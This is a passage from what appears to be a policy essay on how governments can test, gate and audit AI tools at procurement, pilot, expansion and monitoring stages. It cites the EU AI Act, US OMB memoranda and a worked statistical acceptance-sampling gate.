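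Under these rules, when Ontario bought its AI scribes, evaluators would have had to produce the test notes themselves or supervise the bidders, who produced them unobserved. But the evaluators could still have approved all 20 products, because the memorandum sets no minimum score.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to put a principle into a tender: a mandatory requirement, a scoring criterion, or an acceptance test that the product must pass before use. The scheme is conceptual and they have not tried it in a real tender, but it explains Ontario's mistake, which was to make accuracy only a scoring criterion. An acceptance test would have kept a product that recorded the wrong drug off the list until it passed on new recordings.

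M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, intelligence agencies or common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. GSA's maintenance chatbot might well fall under that last exclusion. Buyers can also lose the chance to add test clauses when they order through an existing contract. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they used an existing contract to meet a deadline for a tool that helps write disaster plans, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Test clauses therefore need to be in the framework contracts that agencies order from.

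Many American cities and states rely on what vendors write about their own products. The GovAI Coalition, more than 600 public bodies, has a form that asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about a product's data, testing and intended use. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The forms often lacked the evaluation details buyers need, and vendors often treated them as marketing. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms help start a conversation with a vendor, which seems right as long as the product is then tested.

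A contract can also tie payment to evidence. The agency would pay for a pilot with an option to expand, which it could use only after publishing a result that met a target in the contract. The vendor would then want a proper test to happen on time. Both sides would also have reason to prefer an easy target, so someone outside the project should set it. M-25-22 encourages payment by performance but does not require agencies to publish test results. It only bars contract terms that prevent agencies from sharing them internally.

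### Starting to use it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its duties before a tool is first used. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications or evaluate people's eligibility for welfare. Before using such a tool, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including whom it could affect, how it could harm them, and how staff will oversee it. The body sends the results to a national regulator and registers its use in an EU database, but the regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the body starts using the tool. The developer has separate duties on accuracy, data quality and risk management, but for most of the listed uses it checks its own compliance.

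Rotterdam's fraud model would probably have had trouble meeting the EU AI Act's requirement that training data be "sufficiently representative", because the city's records included far too few young people. But the Act does not require a city to show that a model chooses cases better than the city's old methods did, and Rotterdam never showed this.

The Act has no general exemption for small pilots, unlike the US memorandum that exempted ICE's licence plate tool. It lets a developer test an unfinished tool on real people for up to six months, with one six-month extension. The developer must give the regulator a test plan, register the test and normally get informed consent from the people involved. Consent protects people, but requiring it would have spoiled Amsterdam's pilot of its fraud model, because applicants with something to hide could have refused. The city could instead have met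 all the Act's duties first and then run the pilot as ordinary use. That is safer, but a city must then finish most of the compliance work on a model that it may drop five months later.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment passed in 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses (Galdón-Clavell 2026, *Applied and Filtered*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products (National Law Review). Tools already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though the 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030 for tools meant for public authorities. A city that launches a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for up to 32 months longer than one that launches a few weeks later.

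Agencies can also argue that a tool is not high-risk, because the Act excludes narrow procedural or preparatory tasks unless the tool profiles people. A government inside the EU might claim that a tool like the British interview summariser only prepares a file for an official. The developer itself decides whether the exclusion applies. Outsiders would struggle to check the asylum and border tools that governments do register, because those entries are in a non-public part of the database.

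### Expanding it

A time limit like the EU's would be useful for pilots in general. Permission to run a pilot would lapse on a fixed date unless the agency had published a result and a named official had approved wider use. Under a 12-month limit, New York would have had to either publish accuracy figures for its chatbot or close it by September 2024, well over a year before the city took it down.

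An agency could get around a time limit on pilots by ending one and starting another under a new name. Time spent in the earlier pilot should therefore count toward the limit if the purpose and the people affected stay the same, even if the agency switches to a newer model. New York switched models in the summer of 2024 and could have called the result a new product.

Agencies can also expand in stages and use the places still waiting as a comparison group. The US Social Security Administration had to introduce its new phone platform in some field offices before others, so choosing the order at random would have taken little extra effort. Evaluators could then have compared how often callers to each group of offices called again or came in about the same problem. Other changes at the time, such as the extra staff on the national line, would on average have affected both groups equally.

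British guidance recommends staggered rollouts, but neither American memorandum requires one. Even if a rule did, managers could put the most enthusiastic offices first or complete the rollout before anyone had analysed the results. Requiring the agency to publish each group's results before the next group starts would prevent the second problem.

### A sample gate

A government could write the following gate into a contract or a directive:

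1. Before the pilot starts, the agency defines a failure in writing. For an interview summary, it might be any omission or error that could change the decision.
2. At the end of the pilot, someone outside the project team draws 59 outputs at random from all the tool's live cases.
3. Two checkers who work for neither the team nor the vendor compare each output with the original documents.
4. If they find a failure, the agency may not expand the tool. If they find none, a named official outside the programme may approve expansion or refuse it.
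5. The agency publishes the result and those of any earlier attempts.
6. The approval lapses after a year, or earlier if the vendor changes the model.

If a tool fails in 5% of cases, the chance that 59 random outputs contain no failures is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and the chance is smaller for a worse tool. An agency that finds no failures in 59 random outputs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its tool's failure rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 would be too small, because the chance of no failures at a 5% failure rate would be 5.1%.

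The gate would almost certainly have stopped the Home Office's interview summaries. If 22% of them failed, as in the checks after launch, the chance of passing would have been less than one in two million. If 9% failed, the share that specialists removed during the pilot, the chance would have been about one in 260.

But this gate also stops many good tools. A tool that fails once in 100 cases has only a 55% chance of passing. A larger sample with a few permitted failures supports the same claim and treats good tools more fairly:

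| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 59 outputs, no failures | Chance of passing: 181 outputs, up to 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

The larger sample takes three times as much checking, but an agency that expects to use the tool for years should prefer it. If it permits some failures, the agency should also set a separate rule for the worst kinds, so that an error that gets a claimant deported does not count the same as a misspelt name.

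Even the larger sample of 59 outputs misses a lot. A 5% failure rate across 20,000 summaries would still mean 1,000 faulty summaries. A serious error that occurs once in 200 cases has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample, so testers also need to construct difficult cases. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would have about three outputs in the sample, and even if all three were fine, the group's failure rate could be as high as 63%.

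A tool is more likely to pass if the agency can repeat the test. A tool with a 5% failure rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if nobody improves it. The agency therefore has to publish every attempt and draw new cases each time. Changing the definition of failure between attempts could also make the test easier to pass.

The gate tests outputs but not what officials do with them. It also works badly for fraud scores, because no one can check a score until someone investigates the claim. Fraud-scoring tools need a comparison with randomly chosen claims, which DWP's housing benefit pilot lacked.

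### Keeping it in use

OMB requires contracts to let agencies monitor a product regularly, for example every three or six months. Agencies should also assess the product's value "to the extent practicable" and, "where practicable", decide in advance what would make them stop using it. They can meet most of these requirements without informing the public.

Rules could require departments to publish error rates once a system is live. In Britain, DWP told every council the hit rate from its pilot of housing benefit reviews, but the later fall became public only because campaigners obtained the data. If DWP had published the hit rate each year after the pilot, councils and Parliament could have seen the fall as it happened and asked whether the reviews were still worth the money.

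Someone needs to check the figures an agency publishes, because the agency can choose what to count, as New York did with its chatbot's accuracy. Auditors can test a public chatbot without asking for access. In a 2025 audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's help services, the Auditor General's staff asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

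Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, and Charlie's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. But the result showed a problem that the agency could have found in an afternoon, in a chatbot that had been in service since 2020. The auditors also tested the human alternative, which audits rarely do. They phoned the agency's call centres, where staff gave accurate answers to only 17% of general questions about personal taxes. The two tests are too different to rank Charlie against the staff.

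Tools inside an agency are harder to examine. Barcelona's employment service uses a commercial platform to search for job candidates. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas audits AI systems, analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Staff shortlisted men and women at nearly the same rate overall, but in mid-salary jobs women's rate was 79% of men's. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

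The audit could not establish how far the software caused these gaps, partly because human analysts chose the search words and wrote the shortlists. Neither the city nor the auditors had access to the vendor's matching method or fairness tests, and the city had no record of the candidates the search left out. The purchase contract could have required the vendor to keep this information and share it for later audits.

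American law creates a similar difficulty with prototype agreements. An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. But the U.S. Code exempts companies that gave no government body audit access in the previous year, which are often the newcomers these agreements are meant to attract. The department can also waive the clause if it notifies Congress, and GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

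Approval for an AI tool could expire every year unless an official renews it and publishes an answer to the auditors' findings. If no official was willing to sign the renewal, the tool would stop, so auditors would not need the power to stop it themselves. Giving them that power would involve them in running the programmes they audit.

### Delay, small vendors, paperwork and relabelling

Officials' main objection to such rules is delay. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that standard contracts can take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take a year, so testing may not be the main cause of the delay. When 21 Australian agencies tested a draft AI impact assessment form in 2024, those that completed the full version found that legal review usually took at least several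 weeks, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*.

The sample gate would be quick by comparison. British caseworkers without the AI tool took about 72 minutes to review an asylum transcript. At that speed, two people checking 181 summaries each would need about 434 hours in total. If the tool does save 23 minutes a case, it would make up for those hours after about 1,130 cases, a small share of the tens of thousands waiting for a decision. Clear rules may also speed up adoption. The Australian agencies reported low confidence in using AI while they had no mandatory requirements, and were reluctant to invest in complex projects without a way to show that the projects were safe.

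Delaying an AI tool matters more when the existing service is bad. A strict 5% error limit would block a chatbot that gets one tax question in ten wrong, even if callers to the phone line get a wrong answer most of the time. The rule should therefore also let a tool pass if the agency shows, on the same questions, that it makes fewer serious mistakes than the service it would replace. This comparison needs more test cases than the fixed limit, but it shows whether the tool would be better than the existing service, which is what the public cares about.

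Testing rules could also favour large vendors, which can afford compliance staff. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed vendors that included a one-person company and another with at most ten staff. For such small companies, a test run by the buyer is probably cheaper than obtaining several certificates, because they only have to provide access to the product. There is little evidence on how many small firms drop out because of either requirement.

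The burden then falls on agencies, and officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they lacked access to technical experts. Sharing the work would help. GSA is already testing several AI models for reliability before it awards multi-year contracts for a government-wide chatbot service. It also tests new versions to see whether they are worth their often much higher prices. A small agency could use those results for general reliability and focus its own testing on a sample of its cases.

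Fairly strong evidence shows that rules can produce paperwork without learning. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that key federal AI rules required. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. A 2024 study cited by Galdón-Clavell found that only 5% of the covered employers had posted one, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing results. Employers with bad results may not have published them. The four American agencies in GAO's review did not require staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Veterans Affairs recorded no lessons from the suicide-risk tool it dropped, although it had several other AI purchases for the same purpose.

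Forms can still help. Nearly two-thirds of the Australians who answered a survey about the draft form said it had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed. The agencies had volunteered, and most tested only low-risk uses, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. It suggests keeping the form short and requiring a measured result alongside it. A result such as no failures in 59 cases would require an official to examine those cases, whereas officials can describe a risk as low without checking anything.

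Relabelling is the hardest problem, and it extends beyond civilian AI. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staff at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office warned that the armed services could use rapid prototyping routes to avoid legally required testing. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one such route. The year before, the defence secretary had ordered the office's authorised civilian staff cut from 126 to 30.

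Rules could partly address this by basing duties on what a tool does to people, whatever the agency calls it. Canada's rules already do this for pilots that contribute to decisions about real clients. A government could also set a threshold, so that any tool that has contributed to 1,000 real decisions counts as operational and has to pass the gate. The Chinese visa pilot, ICE's face recognition app and New York's chatbot would probably all have reached that threshold early on. Agencies might still undercount, or argue that a tool did not contribute to a decision. Auditors could check such claims against the tool's usage logs if the contract requires the vendor to keep them.
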